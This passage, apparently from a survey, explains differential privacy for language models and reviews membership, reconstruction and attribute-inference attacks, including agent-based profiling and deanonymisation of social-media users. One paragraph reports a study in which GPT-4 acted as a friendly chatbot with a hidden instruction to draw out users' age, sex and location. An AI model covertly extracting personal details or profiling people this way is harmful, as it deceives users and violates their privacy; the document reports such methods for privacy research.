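Adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. With σ = 1, an attacker who saw the noisy sum and knew every other gradient could guess correctly at most 69% of the time whether the example was in the batch. Choosing batches at random reduces the risk further. With a million examples and batches of 1,000, each example is used in about one step in a thousand, and the attacker doesn't know which steps. The software adds up the privacy losses from all the steps, usually as Rényi divergences, and converts the total into a single (ε, δ) guarantee.

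The visible output of this mechanism is the finished model. Every later answer depends on the training data only through the weights, so answering a question is post-processing and has the same privacy guarantee. The ε doesn't change with the number of answers, and it is the same for someone who downloads the weights. If the developer adds noise only during fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover the data from earlier training.

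### Randomising the direction of each gradient

Gaussian noise is equally likely to push a gradient in any direction. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, tested a metric DP mechanism that favours directions close to the original. It scales every gradient to length 1, which makes it a point x on a sphere, and replaces it with a random point y on the same sphere. The density of y is proportional to

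e^(κ·(x·y)),

where x·y is the cosine of the angle between the two points. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution. At κ = 0 every direction is equally likely, and as κ grows the output stays closer to x. The software then averages the randomised gradients in the batch and updates the weights.

The proof is short. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 doesn't depend on x, so replacing x with x′ changes the logarithm of the density by κ·(x − x′)·y. Since y has length 1, this is at most κ‖x − x′‖. If two batches differ in one gradient, the probability of any output therefore differs by a factor of at most

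e^(κ‖x − x′‖).

This is metric DP with straight-line distance between the scaled gradients. It also holds when distance is measured by angle, because the straight line between two points on a sphere is never longer than the arc. Two points on the sphere are at most 2 apart in a straight line, so setting κ = ε/2 gives an ordinary ε bound for replacing one record in a batch.

But the distance is between gradients, and similar texts can have very different gradients. In a classifier with two classes, changing only the label of a film review from favourable to unfavourable exactly reverses the direction of its gradient. The two scaled gradients are then 2 apart, the maximum, although the text is identical. Turning the theorem into a guarantee about similar texts would require a bound on how fast the direction of the gradient changes as the text changes.

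The ε of this mechanism can't be compared with that of DP-SGD. The usual ε for DP-SGD covers all of training, comes with a small δ, and accounts for the random choice of batches. The directional parameter κ applies per unit of distance between two gradients and has no δ. DP-SGD also adds noise once to the sum of each batch's gradients, while the directional mechanism randomises every gradient separately, so it needs far more noise for the same ε. Faustini and colleagues note that no known theory relates the two guarantees, and they compare the mechanisms by attacking them.

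The experiments needed very large values of κ because the gradients have so many dimensions, one for each of the 592,130 BERT weights trained. If the mechanism treats the gradient as one vector, an ε of 8 between opposite gradients requires κ = 4, which leaves the randomised gradient almost exactly perpendicular to the true one. At κ = 100,000, one of the settings tested, the typical angle is still about 81 degrees. Averaging over a batch cancels much of the randomness, so training can work, but ε between opposite gradients is 200,000 at this setting.

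Even that figure covers only one pass through the data. The proof extends the guarantee from a batch to the whole training set by assuming that the batches are disjoint, so that each record affects only one of them. This holds for a single pass, but the models in the experiments were trained for 3 to 30 passes, and each pass reused every record. With E passes, the total is Eε, or 2 million for BERT's ten passes over one dataset at κ = 100,000. The published algorithm also draws each batch at random, so some records could appear more often than others. Unless the analysis accounts for this random sampling, as the analysis of DP-SGD does, a worst-case bound would have to count every step.

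### Attacks on the noisy models

Faustini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and BERT to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable (the IMDb and SST2 datasets) and sentences as grammatical or not (CoLA). Their membership attacks scored each text by how likely it was to have been in the training data. The usual measure of such an attack is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing.

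The attacks did so badly on normally trained models that the researchers deliberately overfitted some of them. On the overfitted models, the highest AUC for the two main attacks was 0.61, for GPT-2 on CoLA. Adding the least Gaussian noise they tried (ε = 1,000,000) cut it to 0.52. The table shows results for BERT on CoLA, along with those for LAMP, which tries to reconstruct a training text from its gradient. The LAMP score is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order and is 1 for identical texts.

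| ε of DP-SGD | No noise | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership attack, AUC | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| LAMP reconstruction, ROUGE-L | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Faustini and colleagues recommend reconstruction attacks for comparing mechanisms because their success varies with the amount of noise, while that of membership tests does not. A second reconstruction attack, Decepticons, worked well without noise, but its performance dropped sharply at the first noisy setting. LAMP worked poorly on the long IMDb reviews, scoring only 0.07 even without noise. A reconstruction can also leak information despite a low ROUGE-L score. At the lightest noise, LAMP turned "who has seen my snorkel?" into "whokel scene has mynorkel?", which scores 0.22 but still reveals the mention of a snorkel.

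Neither kind of noise was better overall. At the same accuracy, directional noise protected BERT better against Decepticons on the two datasets of short texts, and Gaussian noise protected it better on IMDb. Gaussian noise also had a slight advantage against LAMP on IMDb, but the other comparisons showed no clear difference.

Both reconstruction attacks need access to the gradients. An attacker can see these in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of data. Someone who asks a deployed chatbot questions sees only text computed from the final weights, which combine updates from many batches. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model's responses reveal.

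### What a distance between training sets says about membership

Metric DP can also apply to whole training sets. The distance between two sets with the same number of texts can be defined as the sum of the distances between texts in matching positions. Replacing one text x with x′ then changes the training set by a distance of d(x, x′), so the probability that the trained model falls in any set S can change by a factor of at most e^(ε·d(x, x′)). This limits how well anyone can tell which of two texts the developer used. For example, with ε = 1 per unit of distance, a letter and the same letter with a different date might be at distance 0.1. The probability ratio is then at most 1.11, and if both versions are equally likely beforehand, a guess between them is right at most 52.5% of the time. For the letter and a recipe at distance 8, these limits rise to 2,981 and 99.97%.

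Membership inference usually tests whether the letter was in the training data at all. The guarantee limits such a test directly only if the metric assigns a distance to absence. One way is to add an empty record at the same distance r from every text. By the triangle inequality, no two texts can then be more than 2r apart, so if the furthest texts are 8 apart, r must be at least 4. With r = 4 and ε = 1, a test for presence could be right 98% of the time. Limiting it to 73% requires ε = 0.25. The guarantee is then ordinary DP with a parameter of 1 for adding or removing a record, with extra protection for near-duplicates.

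DP-SGD can represent a missing record as a gradient of zero. This is at most C away from any gradient clipped to length C, while two clipped gradients can be 2C apart. The directional mechanism can't represent a missing record this way, because the zero vector isn't on the sphere. Its theorem covers which record the developer used, and it covers whether a record was used at all only if another would have taken its place.

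In that case the bound depends on what the replacement might have been. If the developer would have drawn it at random from some population, averaging the guarantee over that population gives

Pr[S | x present] ≤ Pr[S | x absent] / E[e^(−ε·d(x, x′))],

where the average E is over the possible replacements x′. With ε = 1, suppose that 1% of the population is 0.1 away from the letter and the rest is 8 away. The permitted ratio is then 107 instead of 2,981. A standard business letter gets more protection than an unusual one because more texts resemble it.

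Near-duplicates also make the meaning of membership less clear. The neighbour attack, which Faustini and colleagues included in their tests, makes small changes to a target text and checks whether the model predicts the original better than the altered versions. Metric DP limits this kind of evidence, since a model trained on an altered version must be nearly the same as one trained on the original. But an attacker can test many similar letters, and if the model predicts all of them unusually well, the attacker can conclude that something like them was in the training data. The guarantee allows this conclusion because training sets without any such letter are far from the real one. Hiding the exact version therefore helps protect the diagnosis only if the versions differ in it.

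The neighbour attack's scores on CoLA probably measure something other than membership, because they barely changed with noise. Its AUC against GPT-2 was 0.17 without noise and 0.16 at ε = 1, so reversing its guesses would have looked like a strong attack that noise couldn't stop. The researchers had balanced the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in the training set but not in the test set, which may explain these scores.

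### Strong attacks on ordinary models

Weak attacks can't show whether models are safe, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA, one of the strongest attacks available, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attacker trains many reference models on random halves of a pool of texts, so each text is in the training data of some reference models but not others. The attacker then compares the target model's error on a text with the errors of both groups and judges which group the target model resembles more. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack.

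With no privacy noise and one pass over an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. It didn't rise steadily with size. The model with 85 million parameters was the most vulnerable, and the largest had an AUC of 0.55. Repetition mattered more. A small model trained twice on half the data had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for one trained once on all of it, and another model reached 0.80 after ten passes.

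These averages include many texts on which the attack is close to guessing. Texts that came late in training were more vulnerable to the attack, and long texts often were too. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were in the training data. Given the first 50 tokens of the most extractable of these 713, the model would produce the next 50 only about once in 100,000 attempts. Hayes and colleagues found no relationship between how easily the attack recognised a text and how easily the model reproduced it.

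A low AUC on a membership test is weak evidence that privacy noise is working, because models trained without noise also have a low AUC when they make only one pass over a huge collection. Fine-tuning data is harder to protect, since the collections are smaller and developers often make several passes over them.

### Planting records to find leaks

An audit can look for the worst case by planting test records, often called canaries. The auditor creates a set of artificial texts, trains the model on a random half of them, and checks whether the model's outputs differ between the two halves. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generated canary emails with a language model at a high temperature, which makes the text unusual but still learnable. They added 3,000 to the Enron emails, kept another 3,000 out, and fine-tuned Google's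 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A text's membership score is its log probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log probability under the original model.

Very high temperatures produced the records whose membership was easiest to detect. Moderate temperatures, from 0.8 to 1.5, worked best for reconstruction, in which the attacker supplies 50 tokens and the model has to complete the next 10. Completely random tokens were harder to detect than the best synthetic emails unless they appeared 30 times, probably because a small add-on has trouble learning them.

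The same researchers also tested what leaks through a model's responses. They had each fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those emails, and tested the second model for the planted records. The second model picks up slight shifts in wording that no single email would show. With each record planted ten times, this attack detected membership and reconstructed the endings of some records, so an unprotected model's output can reveal training data even when the weights are secret. The attack was much less effective than one on the weights. The planted records also made up 6.4% of the training data, far more than one person's emails would.

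As with the audits of rewriting methods, a stronger test can reveal more, and an audit that finds nothing may just have planted the wrong records. When Mitchell and colleagues added DP noise in training, the records they planted leaked in cases where every older kind of planted record had shown no significant leakage. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports a similar problem in its audits of models trained with DP. The audits mostly measured an ε above 1 when training changed all the weights, but not always with LoRA.

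These audits test whether a text was in the training data, using texts chosen to stand out. Someone auditing a metric guarantee would instead plant one of two texts a known distance apart and test which one the developer had used. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. They put ten unusual tokens in front of some training texts, and later ranked the true version of each text among 256 others that differed only in those tokens. With DP at ε = 0.1, the true version ranked about as high as it would by chance.

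### Models fine-tuned with differential privacy

Marek and colleagues mainly tested for ordinary membership in the data used to fine-tune Pythia, an open model with 1 billion parameters. They compared four ways of fine-tuning it on six datasets, some of which came from Pythia's original training data or resembled it. One attacker had a "shadow" model, fine-tuned in the same way on a different part of the same collection. Another had only the public Pythia model for comparison. The table gives the average AUC.

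| Attacker's comparison model and type of data | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model, familiar data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Shadow model, unfamiliar data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Public Pythia, familiar data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Public Pythia, unfamiliar data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Noise clearly reduces the success of both attackers, and at ε = 8 the attacker without a shadow model performs close to chance. Marek and colleagues conclude that data similar to the original training data is more at risk, even if the model has never seen it. The averages support this, but not every result does. When training changed only the last layer, the shadow attack at ε = 8 had an AUC of 0.87 on dissimilar data and 0.70 on similar data.

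The shadow results at ε = 0.1 are too high for the stated guarantee. The limits on error rates for ordinary DP cap the AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is also the limit on the accuracy of a balanced guess. At ε = 0.1 the cap is 0.525, or 0.55 if another record replaces the one left out, and a small δ barely changes this. The average AUC was above 0.6, and one test on computer code reached 0.80. On one collection of books, with all the weights trained, the AUC was 0.75 at ε = 8 and 0.77 at ε = 0.1, so reducing ε by a factor of 80 did not lower it.

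Leakage from single records can't explain these figures if the software's privacy guarantee held. One possible cause is the unit of protection, a chunk of 256 tokens. A book or a code project fills many chunks, and if most of them fall on the same side of the split, the attacker can learn from all of them together. The two sides of the split may also differ in other ways that the shadow model detects. Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 based on these results, but a smaller ε may not fix a problem that comes from the choice of unit or the design of the test.

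Attacks usually fall well below the cap when ε is large. In *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this to what the attacker knows. DP protects even against an attacker who knows every record but one, while a more realistic attacker might know only that the training set is a random half of some larger group. Lowy and colleagues defined a guarantee against this weaker attacker and calculated its parameter for small simulated datasets. In one case with extreme outliers, a mechanism with a standard DP ε of 10 had a parameter of only 0.123 under the new guarantee, which limits the attacker to 53% accuracy.

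Their simulations used only six records, and the improvement depends on the population. The explanation also fails when the dataset has a single record, because the attacker then has no other records to be unsure about. Lowy and colleagues proved that the two guarantees are equivalent in that case. A user's prompt is a single-record dataset, so this explanation can't justify a large ε for a prompt.

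### VaultGemma and the unit of protection

Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, with DP throughout. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes training it from scratch on the same mixture of data as the Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, lists a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At ε = 2, if a sequence is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, a guess about which is true can be right at most 88% of the time. A test with 1% false positives can detect at most 7.4% of the sequences that were in the training data.

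The guarantee applies to each sequence, a fixed-length stretch of training text. It protects a phone number well if the number occurs in only one sequence. If the number occurs in five, group privacy raises ε to 10, and the guarantee no longer prevents someone from becoming nearly certain that the number was in the training data. A long document can also span many sequences, and near-duplicates count separately. Google's own test found no memorised passages, but it probably drew mostly on passages that occurred once. Models seldom reproduce such passages in any case, and the guarantee is weakest for repeated ones.

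Adding noise for DP makes training less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation, according to Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*. Google's model card, *VaultGemma 1B*, reports that a model trained this way scored 62% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only 11% on TriviaQA, which asks for specific facts.

### Rare facts and rare secrets

Weak factual knowledge appears to be a general effect of training with DP. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Most were a random sample, but 355 on science and artificial intelligence were chosen because they were new to the model. They then asked the model to write articles on those 355 topics and had another model check each claim against the real article.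 The table shows the percentage of claims judged correct.

| Topics | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no noise | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

The models trained with noise kept little of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 the articles about AI were slightly less accurate than before fine-tuning. The differences are modest, and the difference at ε = 16 for the articles about AI wasn't statistically significant when the researchers averaged by topic. Human checkers found a larger gap in the better articles about AI, where the source supported 54% of claims without noise and 32% at ε = 16. Perplexity didn't reflect the loss of accuracy, since the models trained with noise often had lower perplexity on the science topics while getting more facts wrong.

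Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors partly to noise in training, which spreads probability over more of the possible next tokens and so makes the model more likely to write a plausible but false name or date. A fact also had to occur several times in the training data before a model trained with DP learned it. VaultGemma's articles were also less accurate than those of the ordinary Gemma models, but this comparison isolates the effect of DP less well because the Gemma 2 model trained on the same data is twice as large.

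A metric guarantee could make the problem worse for small details. Suppose one article gives the year a company was founded as 2021, and a version that says 2023 is at distance 0.1 from it. With ε = 1, the probability that the trained model answers "2021" can be at most 10.5% higher after training on the first version than on the second. If this article is the only source, the model can't learn the year. For it to answer "2021" 90% of the time after one version and 10% after the other, at least 22 such articles would have to give the year. The same limit protects a date of birth in a private letter, because the definition doesn't distinguish rare public facts from rare secrets.

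## Guessing personal attributes from text

A reader can sometimes guess a letter writer's age even if the letter doesn't state a date of birth. Mentioning a school dance, a first mortgage or a new grandchild narrows the range, and several such clues together may allow a close guess. Researchers call this attribute inference. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who puts someone's text into a prompt and asks an off-the-shelf language model for the writer's age, location and other attributes. The attacker adjusts only the wording of the prompt to get the most accurate answers.

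### From a comment about traffic to a profile

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models can infer personal attributes from text. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. The researchers also collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled eight attributes by hand from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%.

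The human readers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web, while GPT-4 had only the comments. Labelling took the readers about 112 hours, and GPT-4 was about 240 times faster and cost a hundredth as much. But the labels were the readers' guesses, so the 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers on attributes they could work out. The figure for a randomly chosen Reddit user would be lower, because many people leave no usable clues.

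In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work of guessing personal attributes among four agents. One plans, one fetches comments in batches of ten, one extracts clues, and one resolves contradictions in the growing profile. They tested it on SynthPAI, a collection of comments from invented people whose true attributes are known. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes the clues in SynthPAI as weak and spread across style, topic and context.

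| Percentage correct | GPT-4, Reddit, one prompt | GPT-5, SynthPAI, one prompt | GPT-5, SynthPAI, AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Age | 78.3 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Education | 67.8 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 62.5 | 68.4 | 78.9 |

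Only the last two columns use the same texts. They show that the agents raised the score for every attribute, with the largest gain for occupation. An attacker doesn't need a commercial model. With Llama-3, which anyone can download, AutoProfiler scored between 50% for income and 92% for place of birth. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models within a family generally guess better, although size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families.

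Du and colleagues also used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to profile real Twitter accounts after masking the names, places, organisations, events and numbers in their posts. They then gave the profiles of verified users to GPT-4, told it that each person was well known, and asked for a name. GPT-4 named the right person for 92% of the profiles built by GPT-4 and 95% of those built by GPT-5. Knowing that the person is well known makes this much easier than identifying a private person. Each GPT-4 profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, while a human profiler needed roughly an hour. For ten especially identifiable Reddit users, the inferred attributes narrowed a LinkedIn search to fewer than five people each, and to a single person in one case. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an automated version of this last step, which searches millions of candidate profiles for accounts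 that belong to the same person.

### Prompts, published text and training data

A chatbot provider can make these guesses about its own users, because every prompt is a sample of the user's writing. Its chatbot can also ask questions to get more information. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 play a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out each user's age, sex and place of residence. The users were simulated and had instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59% of the time.

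An outsider might see a sanitised medical note, or a chatbot's answer based on one. A model can also reveal a fact about someone in its training data, for example by completing a sentence about a named person with their home town. This threatens only people whose information was in the training data, as Staab and colleagues point out, but a model can infer personal attributes from any text someone gives it.

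Users are bad at recognizing which clues matter. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed SynthPAI comments to 240 people in the US and asked which of the eight attributes a model could infer. The participants did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, but only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT's rewrites worked more often, and those of Rescriber, a tool that finds and replaces personal details, worked less often. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text more general or more ambiguous worked better. A mechanism that relies on users to mark sensitive words would therefore miss many of those words.

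### What metric DP limits

Metric DP bounds how well an attacker can tell two texts apart, but here the attacker wants to tell two groups of people apart, and each group writes many different texts. Kawamoto and Murakami (2018), in *Local Obfuscation Mechanisms for Hiding Probability Distributions*, worked out what the guarantee implies in this case. Suppose we can pair the texts of people in Melbourne with those of people in Sydney so that no pair is more than r apart. Applying the metric DP inequality to each pair and averaging gives

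Pr[output in S | Melbourne] ≤ e^(εr) · Pr[output in S | Sydney].

The smallest r for which such a pairing exists is the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the two groups. By Bayes' rule, one noisy text can change the odds of Melbourne against Sydney by a factor of at most e^(εr). With ε = 0.5 and r = 2, a guess between two equally likely cities is right at most 73% of the time.

The pairing has to match how often each text occurs in each group. Suppose people in Melbourne and Sydney send only two different messages, one about trams and one about ferries. The tram message makes up 80% of messages in Melbourne and 20% in Sydney. Each message also occurs in the other city, at distance zero, yet a tram message is four times as likely to come from Melbourne as from Sydney. To match the frequencies, we have to pair 60% of Melbourne's messages with a different message from Sydney, so r is the distance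 between the two messages.

A few revealing texts can make r very large. If one Melbourne message in a hundred names the city, that message may have no close partner. We can leave that 1% out of the pairing and add 0.01 to the right-hand side of the inequality. This keeps the bound useful for everyone else but gives much less protection to the people who named their city. The attacker may also have a more accurate picture of how each group writes than the one we assumed. If the two pictures are within c of each other for each group, Kawamoto and Murakami's bound becomes e^(ε(r + 2c)).

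Hiding the group this way requires noise in proportion to r, which can ruin the text. *Local Distribution Obfuscation via Probability Coupling* (Kawamoto and Murakami, 2019) proves that for looser guarantees, the noise can scale with the earth mover's distance, which averages the distances between pairs instead of taking the largest. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) describes a mechanism that measures the ∞-Wasserstein distance between the possible answers to a query, not between the inputs. A little noise is then enough if the two groups would give nearly the same answers, even if they write very differently.

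Another option is to add decoys. For location services, Kawamoto and Murakami propose sending a slightly noisy location along with several random ones. In tests on Foursquare check-ins in Manhattan, this hid whether a user was male or female better than planar Laplace noise did for the same quality of service, but it gives the user's real location weaker protection. A chatbot user could also send decoy questions, but they would have to look as natural as the real one.

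### A dozen weak cues

Under the bound, a single text may reveal little, but people send many. Suppose a user's messages contain twelve places where people in Melbourne and Sydney tend to choose different words, such as "tram" or "ferry". At each place, 80% of people choose the word typical of their city, independently of their other choices. The distance between the two words is 1. A program on the user's device applies metric DP with ε = 1, keeping the chosen word 73% of the time and otherwise swapping it for the other word.

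The provider then sees the Melbourne word from a Melbourne user with probability

0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64,

and from a Sydney user with probability 0.36. One word allows a correct guess 64% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. But each word multiplies the odds by about 1.77 in one direction or the other. Going with the majority of the twelve words, and guessing when they tie, is right 83% of the time. In nearly a third of cases, at least nine words point to the correct city, and the provider can then be at least 97% sure.

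Without noise, the provider could have guessed correctly from the twelve words 99% of the time, so the program does help. But after five such conversations, the provider has sixty noisy words and is again right about 99% of the time. The guarantee allows this because the exponents for separate cues add up under composition. For twelve cues, it permits a ratio of e^12, or about 163,000, far above the 928 this attacker gets when all twelve words agree. Real cues often overlap, so together they may reveal less than independent ones would.

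Reusing one noisy value can stop an attacker from averaging repeated prices, but it doesn't hide a user's city, because each message contains new words that depend on that city. One Reddit user in Du and colleagues' tests hinted at his height by worrying about whether he would fit in a Mazda Miata. That comment is harmless alone, but the Reddit profiles in the study averaged 857 comments.

### Patterns learned from other people

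Training with DP limits only how much the commuter's own record affects the model, so it doesn't prevent the model from guessing that the commuter lives in Melbourne. The model learned about hook turns from many people's writing, and would make the same guess if the commuter had never posted anything before.

Suppose a model trained without the commuter's record guesses the city correctly 85% of the time. With ε = 0.1, adding the record can lower the error rate from 15% to no less than 15% × e^(−0.1), or 13.6%, so accuracy can't exceed 86.4%. At most 1.4 percentage points can come from the commuter's own record, and the other 85 come from patterns in the population. A smaller ε would reduce only the 1.4 points. A metric guarantee with ε = 1 gives the same bounds for replacing the record with one at distance 0.1.

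A model may instead name a private person's home town only because it memorised their post. A model trained without the post would rarely give that answer, and DP keeps the answer rare when the post is included. A memorised answer can look identical to a guessed one. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to know how often a model trained without the post would have given the same answer.

Some people will still regard the guess about the commuter as a privacy violation, and it may do as much harm as a memorised fact. But a model that couldn't connect hook turns with Melbourne would be less useful to a tourist planning to drive there. Noise in the prompt can limit the guess because the prompt is the evidence about this user. If the program removes "hook turn" before sending the message, the provider's model has less evidence to combine with its general knowledge.

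### Testing sanitised text

Ordinary sanitising tools mostly remove explicit details. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Azure tool that replaced places, ages, organisations and numbers with asterisks, and GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from 86% to 55%. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the attributes that human readers had found easiest to guess, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, because those clues were in slang and context that the tool did not remove.

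Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested what an attacker could learn from a whole sanitised collection. They used patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. The attacker already knew three paraphrased facts from a person's record and used a search model to find the sanitised record that best matched them. Another language model then scored how much of the original record's information the sanitised record contained.

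The table gives the share of information still available. The last column shows how often a model answered the medical question correctly using the sanitised patient description. The synthetic text came from GPT-2, fine-tuned on the private records with or without DP.

| | Leaked, WildChat | Leaked, MedQA | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85% | 85% | 69% |
| Azure tool | 74% | 74% | 67% |
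| Rewriting against a simulated attacker | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic text, no DP | 17% | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 1,024 | 12% | 10% | 42% |
| Synthetic text, ε = 3 | 12% | 8% | 41% |
| No patient description | | | 44% |

DP gave the strongest protection, but the medical text it produced was worse than no text. The guarantee can't explain the protection at ε = 1,024, since it permits almost any leak at that level. The fine-tuned model's poor writing is a more likely explanation. GPT-4o rated the coherence of its medical text at 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for the synthetic text without DP. A larger model might write more useful text at the same ε, but it might also leak more.

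The attacker's three facts alone revealed about 20% of the information in a medical record and 35% in a conversation. The DP text's leak scores of 8 to 12% are lower, so an attacker would have done better to ignore that text. This suggests that the release added little to what the attacker already knew, as DP is meant to ensure. For the Azure tool, by contrast, most of the 74% came from the release. Xin and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the leak.

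These were tests of ordinary DP in training, and the attacker looked for a person's record. The attack would therefore miss a population pattern that several synthetic records shared, even if that pattern revealed something about the person.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

The third row of the table shows results for an anonymiser that Staab and colleagues developed in 2024. In response to one prompt, a language model guesses the author's attributes and explains which clues it used. In response to another, it rewrites the text without those clues, and the cycle repeats. Xin and colleagues ran three rounds with GPT-4o. The leak was 27 points lower than with the Azure tool on medical text and 20 points lower on chats. The text also stayed far more useful than with DP, though it leaked several times as much. The method looked for only eight attributes, while the score covered every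 fact in the record, so the test probably understates how well the method hides those eight.

Like a paraphraser, the anonymiser can hide a prompt from the provider only if it runs on the user's own device. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the small models people can run there may make the text useless. To address this, *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) records the guesses and rewrites that GPT-4o produces for SynthPAI comments, then trains small models to imitate them.

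None of these methods has a proven privacy guarantee. They remove the clues that one simulated attacker detected, and a stronger model might later find others in text that has already been published and can't be withdrawn.

A wrong guess can also make text seem more private than it is. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, showed this with SWAP, a program that replaces words revealing a person's sex with their opposites, so that "she" becomes "he" and "wife" becomes "husband". SWAP misled GPT-4o mini about the sex of 74% of the MedQA patients they tested. It looked more private than any of the real anonymisers on a score that counts only gains in confidence in the true answer. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave the true answer rose from 25% to 77%.

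Metric DP rules out this trick. SWAP always produces "he" from "she" and never from "he", so no finite ε holds between the two.

Some anonymisers mislead the attacker on purpose. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) describes one that rewrites a text until a simulated attacker guesses a wrong value selected in advance. If the attribute has only two values and the program always aims for the wrong one, anyone who knows this can recover the true value by reversing the guess. Selecting the target value at random from options that include the true one avoids this problem.

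The results also depend on which model is used as the attacker. When Duong and colleagues repeated their comparisons with models from other families, 124 of 504 conclusions changed. All but five of these changes were gains or losses of statistical significance, not reversals of which text was more private. In court judgments that mentioned several people, the attacker tended to assume that everyone had the same sex as the first person named, so some apparent failures were guesses about the wrong person.

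### Few direct tests of metric DP

Published tests rarely combine a metric DP mechanism with a language model that guesses attributes. *How do we measure privacy in text?* (Ren, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers that measured the privacy of anonymised text. Sixteen reported a theoretical bound such as ε, but only nine measured attribute inference. The attacker in these nine was usually a classifier trained on original or anonymised text.

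The closest tests of word-by-word noise use trained classifiers to check whether it hides who wrote a text. Meisenbacher and colleagues also tested whether it hides gender when the privacy budget is spread unevenly. Such a classifier needs many labelled examples and learns one attribute at a time, whereas a language model needs no examples and can use a single mention of a hook turn, which the classifier's training set would not have contained. Kawamoto and Murakami measured how well metric DP hides an attribute, but in location data, not text.

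In the earlier results on noisy words, the mechanism tends either to keep a word or to replace it with an unrelated one, which suggests what a direct test might find. At settings where most words survive, most clues to the author's age or city should too, and a model reading dozens of comments needs only some of those clues. When few words survive, the guesses should fail, but the text should also be useless for most purposes. Between these extremes, whether the guesses succeed depends on how many separate clues a person leaves, which the ε for a single word doesn't reflect.

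## Which distance between texts to use

How well metric DP hides a clue depends on the distance between that clue and its alternatives, and text has no natural unit of distance. The table compares the distances in the seven cases.

| Case | Space and distance | Unit of ε | Best hidden | Still visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy words | Word vectors; straight-line distance, added up over positions | Unit of vector distance | Choices between words with nearby vectors | The number of words; choices between distant words |
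| Noisy numbers | Numbers; difference in value | Year, dollar or step | Small differences | Large differences; the surrounding text |
| Rewriting by sampling | Whole texts; all pairs equally far apart | Output token | All differences equally, but weakly at readable settings | Facts that survive the paraphrase |
| Noise in embeddings and answers | Input vectors; straight-line distance or total difference in coordinates | Unit of vector distance | Differences between nearby vectors | Tokens whose vectors are far apart relative to the noise |
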